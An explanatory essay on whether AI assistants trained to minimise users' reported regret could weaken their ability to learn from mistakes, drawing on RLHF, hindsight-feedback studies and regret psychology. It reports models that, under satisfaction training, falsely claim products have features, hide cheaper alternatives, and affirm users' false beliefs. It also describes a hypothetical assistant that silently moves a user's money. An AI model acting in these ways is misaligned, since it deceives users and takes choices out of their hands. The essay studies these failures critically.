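# AI assistants that spare users regret, and what this does to learning from mistakes

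## What regret is, and why an assistant might be built to reduce it

An AI assistant is a program, usually a large language model with access to other software, that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks for a person. Its developers have to decide what counts as doing this well. One possible measure is regret, meaning how often users look back and wish they had chosen differently. Reducing regret seems good for users, but people also learn from what they regret, so an assistant that prevented regrets might also prevent some of that learning.

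Suppose a man in his first job pays rent on the first of the month and gets his salary on the fifth. He lets an assistant manage his bank account. Whenever a payment would overdraw the account, the assistant moves money from savings or delays the payment for a few days, without telling him. A year later he has paid no overdraft fees, no shop has declined his card, and he would sincerely say that he regrets none of the year's spending. He knows that his account works, but he may well not know that his rent is due four days before his pay arrives, or that his June holiday would have overdrawn the account without the assistant, because nothing ever happened to show him. If the bank had charged him twice in the spring, he might have moved the rent date himself, or he might have paid the fees and carried on as before.

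The assistant in this story practises silent prevention, which means stopping a mistake without telling the person that he was about to make it. It could instead have sent an explained warning, saying that the payment would overdraw him and why. He avoids the fee either way, but the warning also gives him information he could use for self-correction, which means noticing his own mistake and acting differently next time without being prompted.

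### The three parts of regret

Regret is the painful judgement that things would have turned out better if one had chosen differently. In *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’*, the psychologists Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg divide it into three parts: a picture of how one's action turned out, a sense of responsibility for that action, and a picture of the better outcome another action would have brought. Their example is a customer who tries the seasonal latte, dislikes it, and thinks of the usual coffee she could have ordered.

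The third part separates regret from disappointment. Zeelenberg (1999) explains in *The use of crying over spilled milk* that in disappointment, a person compares what happened with what they expected, so an unwelcome birthday present can disappoint someone who made no choice. Regret requires a choice, and it comes with a sinking feeling, an urge to kick oneself and a wish for a second chance.

Psychologists disagree about whether regret requires a feeling of responsibility. Zeelenberg reports that people regret a bad outcome more when they feel more responsible for it, but he notes that others think regret can occur without that feeling. The dispute matters when an assistant does some of the choosing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In one cluster of about fifty instances,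 users had sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. Some wrote "it wasn't me", and some wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. They disowned the words but still blamed themselves for using them, so handing over the choice did not spare them regret.

### Felt, reported and warranted regret

Felt regret is the emotion itself. Reported regret is what a user says or shows about it. Warranted regret is what a person would have reason to feel if they knew what really happened and what else they could have done. The people who sent those messages seem to have had all three: they felt regret, they said so, and many of them had damaged a relationship.

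Reported regret and reason for regret differed sharply in another cluster from the same data, also of about fifty instances. These users came to believe in conspiracies, or in coordinated surveillance of themselves, after Claude had agreed with them. Acting on these beliefs, they ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and in some cases lost money. Most said they still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. If the beliefs were as false as the classification implies, these users had about as much reason for regret as anyone in the study, yet a survey of reported regret would have counted their conversations as successes.

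A person can also feel regret and not mention it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted picture of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because they could detect regret only when the user voiced it in the same conversation, and someone may act on advice, regret it and never come back to say so.

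Incentives can also make the regret people report differ from the regret they feel. Zeelenberg retells a puzzle by the philosopher Roy Sorensen in which you choose between $1 and $10, and receive a further $100 if you regret your choice. Nobody who knows about the bonus can regret taking the $1, since the regret would earn them $100 and make it a good choice, but they can still say they regret it. Conversely, an assistant that made complaining awkward would receive fewer reports of regret without reducing the regret itself.

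Finally, some regrets have little justification. Zeelenberg imagines a person who regrets not buying a house before prices doubled, even though they couldn't have afforded it then. He adds that this regret may still be useful if it prepares the person for the next opportunity. Conversely, someone whose parents die suddenly may have good reason to regret an unresolved quarrel, but nothing they do later can mend it. Whether a regret is justified is therefore a separate question from whether it teaches anything, and we can't answer either one by counting regrets.

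Machine-learning researchers also use "regret" to mean the gap between the best reward available and the reward obtained, which doesn't require anyone to feel anything. A program that keeps picking an option worth 0.5 points on average, when another is worth 0.7, adds 0.2 to its regret each time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) defines the regret of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from acting optimally minus the expected return from taking $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that minimises this technical kind of regret. Calling a model "regret-minimising" may therefore have nothing to do with whether its users are sorry about anything.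 *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) is unusual among studies of recommender systems in counting what the user lost by following a recommendation.

### Why later regret looks like a good measure

Most of the data a company can easily record about its users comes before they know how the advice turned out. A click shows that something attracted a person, and a thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. A user who reports regret a week later has usually seen the outcome. Hindsight feedback, a rating that the user gives once the consequences of the advice are known, is appealing for this reason. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained experimental models on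 a simulated version of it.

Research on social media also suggests that engagement, such as clicks, is a poor guide to what people want. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, found that people were far less likely to regret using an app when they could name a goal of their own for opening it, and more likely to regret staying when the app pushed content it had selected. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which tries to predict regretted sessions from wearable sensors and context, treats regret as the user's own judgement that a session conflicted with what they otherwise valued. Designers can link this judgement to a particular session, which they can't do with a monthly satisfaction score. Yet at least one large platform still targets engagement. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*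 (2026) describes research in which X's feed prioritised engagement above everything else.

*Before You Scroll Again* cites a well-known pattern in which people regret their actions more in the short term, while regrets over things they failed to do build up over the years. A developer who surveys users after a week will hear about foolish purchases but miss the jobs people never applied for. An assistant trained on those answers would have a reason to advise caution. It also makes little sense to aim for no regret at all, because some choices can lead to regret whatever the outcome. In Zeelenberg's example, someone who bets on a horse regrets the bet if the horse loses and may regret not betting more if it wins.

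### The worry in four steps

The concern about learning needs one more term. Negative feedback is any sign, from the world, another person or a test, that a choice was mistaken. An overdraft fee is negative feedback, and so is a friend's wince. The argument then runs:

1. Training rewards the assistant when users report little regret.
2. Preventing users' mistakes, or softening the negative feedback that follows them, lowers reported regret.
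3. People need some mistakes and some negative feedback in order to correct themselves.
4. So people who rely on such an assistant become worse at self-correction.

Step 1 is a claim about how companies and laboratories train their models, and their own documents are the place to check it.

For step 2, the relevant evidence is how trained models behave and how users respond to them. We can look for it in each of the three parts of regret, since an assistant can lower regret by acting on any of them. It can improve the outcome or make it look better than it was. It can take over the choice, which may weaken the user's sense of responsibility. It can also leave the better alternative unmentioned. A 1996 experiment by Zeelenberg and colleagues suggests that many users would accept this last approach. People chose between two equally attractive gambles, one riskier than the other, knowing they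 would learn the result of the one they picked. Some would also learn the safer gamble's result whatever they chose, and most of this group chose the safer gamble. Others would always learn the riskier gamble's result, and they leaned towards the riskier one. By choosing the gamble whose result they would learn anyway, people avoided finding out how the other one turned out.

Still, step 2 is only the claim that these methods *work*. Training may not lead a model to use them, because honest and accurate advice also lowers regret. A model will learn whichever approach its training makes easiest, and we need experiments to find out which one that is.

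Step 3 belongs to psychology and education. Zeelenberg describes a suggestive study by Taylor in which participants managed a trucking company and sent each delivery to an island by bridge or by tunnel. Half the deliveries arrived late whichever route they chose. After a delay, participants learned whether the other route would have been on time. They later overestimated how often delays had been avoidable and underestimated how often they had been unavoidable. Regret seems to have made the avoidable delays more memorable, but it also distorted participants' estimates, and there was no better policy for them to learn because the delays did not depend on the route. The study supports the idea that regret strengthens memory, but is much weaker support for the idea that people choose better as a result.

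Testing step 4 requires trials that give some people an assistant, take it away, and then compare how well they do the task alone with how well people who never had it do. Evidence for the first three steps can't replace such trials, because people may need only a few mistakes to learn, and even a very protective assistant may leave them enough. They can also learn from an explained warning, or from watching a friend get into debt.

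People are not always worse off when a skill weakens. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not count someone as disempowered who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. On their account, losing a skill does harm when the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. By that test, losing the ability to manage his own money might or might not harm the man with the overdraft assistant. Much depends on whether he will always have the assistant.

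The worry therefore applies only to an assistant whose training mainly rewards low reported regret, and no developer has publicly described deploying one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the considerations behind ChatGPT's reward signals include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. In an April 2025 update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further signal. It believes that these ratings probably amplified the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or approve of users regardless of the merits, and it began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. The ratings record approval at the time of the answer, which hindsight feedback is supposed to improve on. Liang and colleagues wrote in the same year that,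 to their knowledge, companies whose chatbots advise shoppers and other customers also trained them on immediate satisfaction.

The "and so on" may cover signals that OpenAI has not named, and both accounts are more than a year old. OpenAI also seems to be moving towards measures taken later. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says OpenAI judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for and whether they come back. It adds that OpenAI is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It does not mention regret. The overdraft assistant would pass both tests, because the man's bills get paid and he has every reason to keep using it.

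## How an assistant can be trained to lower reported regret

Developers collect many user judgements, such as thumbs-up ratings, and later use them to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can produce an assistant that informs people or one that misleads them, depending partly on what the raters know when they judge it.

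### How ratings train a model

Developers usually start with a model that they have already trained to imitate good example dialogues. Raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. From thousands of these choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They fit the scores so that they predict the raters' choices:

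$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, raters should pick the first about 73% of the time.

In the final step, the assistant produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the original model limits the changes. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the pairs of responses that raters compared, a method called direct preference optimisation. Both methods make the assistant produce more of what the raters preferred, whatever their reasons.

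When an assistant gives advice, a user's preference is partly a forecast of how well the advice will turn out. If the assistant tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, she rates the conversation well partly because she now expects a good television. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value, the benefit a user expects given her current beliefs. An assistant can raise it by steering her towards a better television, or by making her more optimistic even if no television in the shop meets her needs.

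*Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, adds that developers find longer-term outcomes hard to turn into a training signal.

### What changes when the rating comes later

Liang and colleagues developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a consequence before they judge. They simulated both the customers and the consequences because exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be expensive and sometimes unethical.

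Their main task is an online shop with three versions of a product, such as a television or a dishwasher. Each version has a price and eight features. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and otherwise wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot has a table of the features, although some entries are unspecified. The customer can't see the table and has to ask. Training then goes as follows:

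1. A large language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbots of two different stores, and decides whether to buy.
2. The same model, now acting as a simulator of the world, reveals whether the chosen item meets the requirement.
3. The simulated customer says which store gave the more satisfactory service.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these preferences, using 10,000 comparisons.

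The ordinary RLHF version left out the second step. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which were small even by 2025 standards.

The simulator takes the outcome from the product facts, not the conversation, so a chatbot can't improve the outcome by describing it more favourably. The simulator therefore doesn't have to be very accurate either. Liang and colleagues scored each decision at 0 if the customer bought nothing, at −1 if the item failed the requirement, and otherwise at the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. After RLHF, Llama-2-7B earned near-perfect satisfaction ratings while its customers averaged −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight from the large simulator instead, they averaged 0.18. When the small chatbot model did its own simulating, less accurately, they still averaged 0.12.

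Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
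|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, even though one led to nearly three times the rate of returns of the other.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same shop to study how RLHF had produced this result. When the cheapest item lacked the desired feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and in 67.9% after. When the table didn't specify the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the model internally treated as true, using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and concluded that its commitment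 to reporting the truth had weakened more than its grasp of the truth.

RLHS therefore corrects a serious fault by removing much of the reward for advice that pleases the customer now and disappoints her later. In this shop, it reduced immediate satisfaction only slightly. This result is also evidence against assuming that a model trained on later judgements will learn to manipulate them, since the easiest thing to learn here was mostly to tell the truth.

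The study is weaker evidence about regret. Participants spent about five minutes shopping for things they had been told to want. A buyer who returns a television because the chatbot lied about it may feel cheated without thinking she chose badly. Non-buyers received no further information and had nothing to return, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a suitable purchase would have caused no measured regret. The researchers measured returns only after training. During training, they rewarded the service that a simulated customer preferred in hindsight, which is similar but not identical to rewarding low regret.

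### An objective with regret in it

A developer who wanted to use reported regret directly could train an assistant to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[S_0 - \lambda R_T\right]$$

where

- $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, meaning how it responds in each situation
- $S_0$ is the satisfaction rating the user gives straight after the conversation
- $R_T$ is the regret the user reports at a later time $T$, which is zero if they report none
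- $\lambda$ is a positive weight, the amount of satisfaction the developer would give up to avoid one unit of reported regret
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over users and conversations.

Suppose the shop's return rates apply to all customers, and $R_T$ is 1 for a return and 0 otherwise. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback then scores $3.74 - 0.64\lambda$, and the one trained on hindsight scores $3.69 - 0.23\lambda$. The hindsight-trained chatbot scores higher once the weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.12, so a developer who would give up an eighth of a rating point to prevent one return should prefer it.

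An assistant can lower $R_T$ in at least six ways. It can improve the user's outcomes, which reliably helps the user, or lead the user to report the same regret less often, which never helps. It can also take over decisions, hide alternatives, reassure the user or change the user's standards, and each of these can help or harm depending on the case.

Much of what happened in the shop was due to better outcomes, since customers who bought suitable televisions had little reason to return them. The overdraft assistant takes over decisions. The man gains if it decides well and he is glad to be rid of the chore, but he may lose if it decides badly or if he would have wanted a say.

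Liang and colleagues report a failure in which the hindsight-trained chatbot hid alternatives from a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950, option B had them for $770, and the table didn't specify whether option C had them. The chatbot presented A as the only suitable machine, and the customer bought it. The simulated hindsight covered only the item a customer chose, so it would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable. The customer had overpaid by $180 but knew of no reason to regret her purchase. Leaving out alternatives can also be kind, since few people benefit from hearing that the sofa they bought last month is now half price.

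Reassurance helps someone who keeps blaming herself for a sensible choice that turned out badly. It does harm when the choice was a mistake she could still correct. Some users have acted on false beliefs and reported no regret. Assistants seem inclined to reassure. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. When the researchers gave the same conversations to deployed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed users' actions at close to the same rate as the chatbot. Newer models may behave differently.

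An assistant can also change the standards people use to judge their choices. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people, after choosing, came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. An assistant that praised every purchase might strengthen this effect. But a change of standards isn't bad in itself, since people also change their standards when they learn to enjoy difficult novels.

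Ratings can mislead because users don't rate every response, even when nobody tries to discourage complaints. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that tried to train a chatbot on predictions of users' thumbs-up ratings. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often skipped the rating and rated the concrete answer that came later, so predicted ratings were higher for long answers than for questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so predicted ratings were higher for flattery too. The team stopped optimising these predictions directly and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

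*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests that models could learn from what people do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. People don't return things just to be polite, and every interaction produces some signal. But the dishwasher customer wouldn't have returned anything, and the paper acknowledges that behaviour is a biased signal. It also leaves open whether the approach works over long periods.

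### What the objective leaves out

Unaided performance, $A_T$, is how well a person does a task once the assistant is gone. It does not appear in $J$, so two assistants that produce the same satisfaction and the same reported regret get the same score, even if one leaves its users able to do the task alone and the other doesn't.

Suppose the man's bank offers two versions of the overdraft assistant. One moves the money silently, and the other first sends him a warning about his rent date, with an explanation. Neither lets him go overdrawn, and he reports no regret with either. He finds the warnings slightly annoying, so he rates the silent version 4.5 and the other 4.4. The silent version scores 0.1 higher overall, and a larger $\lambda$ doesn't change that, because $\lambda$ multiplies reported regret, which is zero for both.

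The objective neither rewards nor penalizes the assistant for its effect on people's abilities. An assistant that taught people well would score no lower, provided that they enjoyed the teaching or at least didn't mind it. Any harm to self-correction would be a side effect, which makes it easy to miss.

### Would a later question catch the loss?

A defender of the objective can reasonably reply that ability doesn't need its own term, because people care about it. If the man loses the ability to manage his money and this later harms him, he will regret having relied on the assistant, and $R_T$ will include that regret if $T$ is late enough. Some learners do report this kind of regret, saying they wish they had relied less on AI.

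Liang and colleagues' theory lends the reply some support. They consider a rater who sees what happens for $N$ steps after the conversation, and they ask how far the unseen remainder could change a comparison between two assistants. The answer is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before it. Take steps of a week and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. With no hindsight, the unseen future could shift the comparison by up to 9 times the difference between the best week and the worst. After 50 weeks of hindsight, the limit is about 0.05 times that difference.

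But the limit falls so fast partly because a $\gamma$ of 0.9 gives distant weeks almost no weight. For someone who cares more about the future, $\gamma$ might be 0.99. The limit then starts at 99 and is still about 60 after 50 weeks, so a survey at the end of the first year could miss most of what matters. The proof also assumes that the rater's choices reflect the true value of what happened during those weeks, apart from random error. For lost ability, this assumption holds only if the person notices the loss and traces it to the assistant.

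While the assistant works, the man can't easily tell whether he could manage his payments himself, because nothing tests it. He would find out if he changed to a bank that didn't support the assistant, but he might answer a survey years before that.

Tracing the problem to the assistant is harder still. When his card fails at the new bank, he could blame the bank or the early rent date. He could also regret leaving the assistant, which seems the most natural reaction, since everything went well while he had it. That regret would count in the assistant's favour if the survey asked whether he regretted using it. To regret relying on the assistant, he has to imagine a year without it, in which he paid a fee or two and learned to move his rent date, and he may not think of that.

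The closest evidence comes from *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study that asked people to judge a chatbot's answers twice. Eight participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a conversation when they discussed a topic such as travel or homework with a chatbot, and again when they later opened an email with similar content, such as a hotel booking. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings.

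The eight participants changed their trust ratings 40 times, 32 of them downwards. Trust was the only one of five qualities whose change was statistically significant, and only just ($p = 0.045$), which is weak evidence with so few participants. The interviews are more informative about how people notice errors. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to her colleagues. She learned it was wrong because one of them told her the policy no longer existed, and she then checked another source.

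Participants also needed help connecting an outcome with the advice behind it, even for a single answer from about two days earlier. The extension showed them their original question and the answer, and some used a record of the websites they had visited to reconstruct their reasoning. When a skill weakens over a year, there is no particular conversation to reopen and no email that reveals the loss. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't measure ability, and they acknowledge that two weeks is too short to detect slow changes. They also can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterward that one should have known.

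The wording of a question about regret matters as much as when it is asked. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model, and measures whether they regretted disclosing personal information. That question suits a study of personalised assistants, but it would not prompt anyone to consider whether they could still handle an argument with a partner without help.

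A developer could ask people directly whether they feel less able than before. This would help the developer notice a loss of ability, and would work better than a survey about regret in general, but the answers would still depend on people judging their own ability accurately while the assistant is doing the work. A complaint that arrives after a year also concerns thousands of small actions, and the developer would have to decide which of them to discourage. Simulation could shorten the wait, but the simulator would need a realistic model of how people gain and lose skills, whereas the one in the shop only had to check a product's features.

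### Endorsement depends on the date

Kanwal and Tran build the later judgement into their definition of a well-behaved assistant. They argue that assistants change what people want as well as what they get, and that designers should put limits on this. One of their five proposed limits is reflective endorsement. Write $\tau$ for everything that happens from the start until a final time $T$, including the assistant's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences, and $\theta_T$ for the preferences the person holds at the end. The constraint is

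$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $D_{\text{refl}}$ is the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their preferences at time $T$. It is high if they would prefer some readily available change to the course of events. The tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is how much dissatisfaction the designers accept.

With a term in the objective, as in $J$, every further reduction in reported regret increases the reward, so training continues to favor whatever lowers it, including concealment if that works. A constraint removes this incentive once dissatisfaction is below the tolerance, although an assistant could still use concealment to get below it.

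The result also depends on $T$, as Kanwal and Tran recognise when they call reflective endorsement "horizon-relative". If they asked the man after twelve months with the overdraft assistant, he would endorse the whole year. If they asked after eighteen months, when he had spent half a year at the new bank and paid several fees, he might wish he had received warnings instead. The assistant could therefore satisfy the constraint at one date and violate it at the other, even though the man's first year was the same. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead, but they use a single fixed date for simplicity.

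When users judge a choice at a later date, the assistant has had longer to shape the preferences they judge it by, so the later judgment isn't necessarily fairer. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from a person's past preferences gives no weight to their future selves.

Kanwal and Tran's other limits cover some of these gaps. One restricts how far and how fast an assistant may shift a person's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Another forbids the assistant from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences. Silent prevention could satisfy both. The man wanted to avoid fees before he had the assistant, and he still does. He also never knew that his rent was due before his pay arrived, so the assistant hasn't made him any less informed by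 not telling him.

A further limit, empowerment, comes closer to protecting ability. Under it, an assistant that is unsure what a person wants should preserve their power to shape their own future. But the man almost certainly wants to avoid overdraft fees, so the limit would barely constrain the assistant in his case. Its effect would also depend on whether the designers counted his options with the assistant or without it. With it, he can pay every bill, so by that count he may have lost nothing.

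Kanwal and Tran offer this as a framework and leave open how designers should find out what a person endorses. For lost ability, one option would be to switch the assistant off for a few months and then ask the man what he endorses. By then he would know much more about what he could do alone, and so would the developer, who could count his overdrafts.

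## How regret changes later choices, and when it teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose the man with the overdraft assistant has moved to a bank that doesn't support it, and his card fails at a supermarket till. Psychologists who study regret think an embarrassment like this can help him choose better next time. But he has to go through several steps before he manages his account better, and he could fail at any of them.

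### From a bad outcome to a different choice

If everything goes well, the sequence looks like this:

1. **A bad outcome.** The card fails.
2. **A comparison.** He pictures himself walking out with his groceries.
3. **Responsibility.** He accepts that his own choices emptied the account, and that the bank did nothing wrong.
4. **A specific conclusion.** "If I had checked when my rent goes out, the card would have worked."
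5. **A changed intention.** He decides to move the rent date.
6. **Changed behaviour.** He rings his landlord.

The first three steps supply the three parts of regret. Psychologists call the thought in step 4, about what might have been, a counterfactual. A counterfactual is upward when the person imagines something better ("if only") and downward when they imagine something worse ("at least").

Epstude and Roese's functional theory of counterfactual thinking (2008) holds that thoughts about what might have been mainly serve to improve later behaviour, by two routes. On the content-specific route, the thought itself contains the plan. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* gives the example of someone caught in the rain who thinks "I could have avoided this if I remembered to bring an umbrella" and brings one next time. On the content-neutral route, the bad feeling makes the person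 try harder in general. Someone who felt foolish at the till might become more careful with money but still not know when their rent is due.

The same review describes an experiment on the link between steps 4 and 5. Participants read about a small mishap, such as spilled milk, and then either read a counterfactual ("I could have been more careful") or, in control trials, judged how often such things happened to them. They then answered yes or no to a statement such as "In the future I will be more careful". People answered faster after reading the counterfactual, which suggests that it had already brought the intention to mind, but not that they would act on it.

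Zeelenberg and Pieters's regret regulation theory (2007) places more weight on the emotion. They argue that regret helps people remember their mistakes, pushes them to repair the damage and prepares them to choose differently when a similar choice comes up. Roese, Summerville and Fessel (2007), in *Regret and Behavior*, say they have no substantive disagreement with the theory, but the difference in emphasis matters for an assistant. If people learn mainly from the specific conclusion they draw, an explained warning can supply that conclusion without the embarrassment, but it may achieve much less if they learn mainly from the pain.

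According to the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, thinking about what might have been improves persistence and performance when a similar situation can recur and the person believes it could go differently. Without such an opportunity, thinking about how things could have gone better brings no benefit.

### Does the feeling do any work?

The best-known evidence that regret changes later choices comes from a gambling experiment that Camille, Coricelli and colleagues published in 2004 as *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*. In each round, participants chose one of two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two possible results, which ranged from losing 200 French francs to winning 200. In some rounds only the chosen wheel spun. In others both did, so participants also learned what the other choice would have brought them. They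 then rated their feelings from −50 to +50.

The other wheel's result strongly affected how the 18 healthy participants felt about their own. Losing 50 felt very bad if the other wheel had won 200, and roughly neutral if it had lost 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy when the other wheel had won more. Five other participants had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. These patients liked winning and disliked losing, but the other wheel's result did not affect how they felt, even though the experimenter checked in every round that they had taken it in.

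The healthy participants also earned more, gaining about 367 francs on average, 297 of them in the rounds where both wheels spun. The patients had the same information but seem not to have used it. They lost an average of 110 francs and did no better when they could see both wheels.

This is suggestive evidence that regret helps people learn, but it doesn't establish cause. Researchers can't assign brain damage at random, and the orbitofrontal cortex also helps people evaluate rewards, so the patients may have lost more than regret. Three other patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes felt regret and chose normally, which helps rule out frontal damage in general as the explanation, though three is a very small sample. The game was also unusual, because Camille and colleagues arranged for the gamble with the higher expected value (its average result, given the odds) to win less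 often than the other one, so that participants would lose often enough to feel something. Avoiding regret was associated with higher earnings in that game but might not be in others.

Researchers can also change regret directly. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making*, volunteers played similar gambles while a weak current passed through electrodes on their scalps. They reported less regret than volunteers who received a sham treatment. This is experimental evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to regret, but it doesn't settle whether regret contributes to learning.

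Children allow a more natural comparison, because they begin to feel regret at about six or seven. A single school class contains some children who feel it and some who apparently don't yet. O’Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014), in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions*, ran four experiments with 326 children. A child picked one of two coloured boxes and won a token. The experimenter then revealed that the other box, whichever it was, held ten tokens, and asked whether the child felt happier, sadder or the same.

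The next day the child faced the same two boxes, with the same prizes inside, and could pay one token to switch. A control pair of boxes had one token in each, so paying to switch was a waste. The researchers counted a child as having learned only if the child switched for the ten tokens and did not switch in the control pair.

In one experiment with six- and seven-year-olds, 26 of the 38 children who had felt regret passed this test, compared with 10 of the 32 who hadn't. In a larger repeat, the figures were 38 of 61 and 18 of 52. Neither age nor vocabulary explained the difference. But this is an association too, since the researchers didn't decide which children would feel regret. They cite other work in which children who could switch more easily between two rules were also more likely to feel regret. This flexibility might help a child choose well with or without regret.

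In their last experiment, the experimenter asked every child what was in each box before the second day's choice. Nearly all of them remembered, including those who had felt no regret. Of the 24 children who had felt no regret, 21 then switched to the box with ten tokens, as did 35 of the 36 who had felt regret. In the two earlier experiments, where the experimenter didn't ask this question, only 18 of 32 and 36 of 52 children without regret had switched.

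O'Connor and colleagues suggest that both groups had the memory, and that regret made children recall it unprompted. The study compared separate groups of children, so its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. Some children also switched just because they wanted something new, since 15 of the 24 children without regret also paid to switch in the control pair. But when the researchers asked why they had chosen the other box, 15 of the 24 mentioned its better prize, a much larger share than in the earlier experiments.

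So a plain question about the facts had much of the same effect as regret, and it hurt nobody. This is encouraging for warnings that come with an explanation. However, an adult had to ask the question at the right moment, while the children who felt regret corrected themselves without help. Nobody tested whether the children without regret would have switched unprompted a week later.

### Regret before the choice

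Adults also experience anticipated regret, the expectation that they would be sorry if a choice turned out badly. This can lead them to correct a choice before anything has gone wrong. The man at the new bank might reach for a pair of expensive shoes, imagine his card failing again, and check his balance before buying them.

Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, looked for this in 15 people who played the wheels of fortune in a brain scanner. To separate it from ordinary calculation, they gave each pair of gambles a score for regret. If $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the best and worst results of gamble 1, and $x_2$ and $y_2$ those of gamble 2, then the pull of anticipated regret towards gamble 1 is

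$$r = |y_2 - x_1| - |y_1 - x_2|$$

The first term is the most someone could regret choosing gamble 2, which happens when gamble 2 gives its worst result and gamble 1 gives its best. The second term is the most they could regret choosing gamble 1.

Suppose gamble 1 offers a 20% chance of winning 200 points and otherwise loses 50, while gamble 2 offers an 80% chance of winning 50 and otherwise loses 50. Gamble 2 is better, with an average payoff of 30 points compared with 0 for gamble 1. But someone who takes gamble 2 could lose 50 and see gamble 1 win 200, a gap of 250, while the largest gap after taking gamble 1 is 100. Here $r$ is the difference, 150, so regret favours the worse gamble. The formula doesn't include how likely each of these comparisons is.

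When participants knew that they would see both wheels, expected value and anticipated regret each helped predict their choices. Participants also made regret-avoiding choices more often as the session went on and their regrets accumulated. Part of the orbitofrontal cortex was active when they learned that they had chosen badly, and again just before later choices, as if they were briefly rehearsing the feeling. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the idea that people learn to expect regret from having felt it.

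It is less clear that people learn to choose better. Coricelli and colleagues point out that participants sometimes avoided regret even when doing so lowered their expected value. They also mention the Dutch postcode lottery, which may owe its success to people imagining how they'd feel if their postcode won and they had no ticket. *Regret Avoidance* summarises seven experiments with 538 people in which the prospect of feedback made them take more risks, even when the risky option was worse. The change appeared right after the instructions, before anyone had received feedback, so it did not come from experience.

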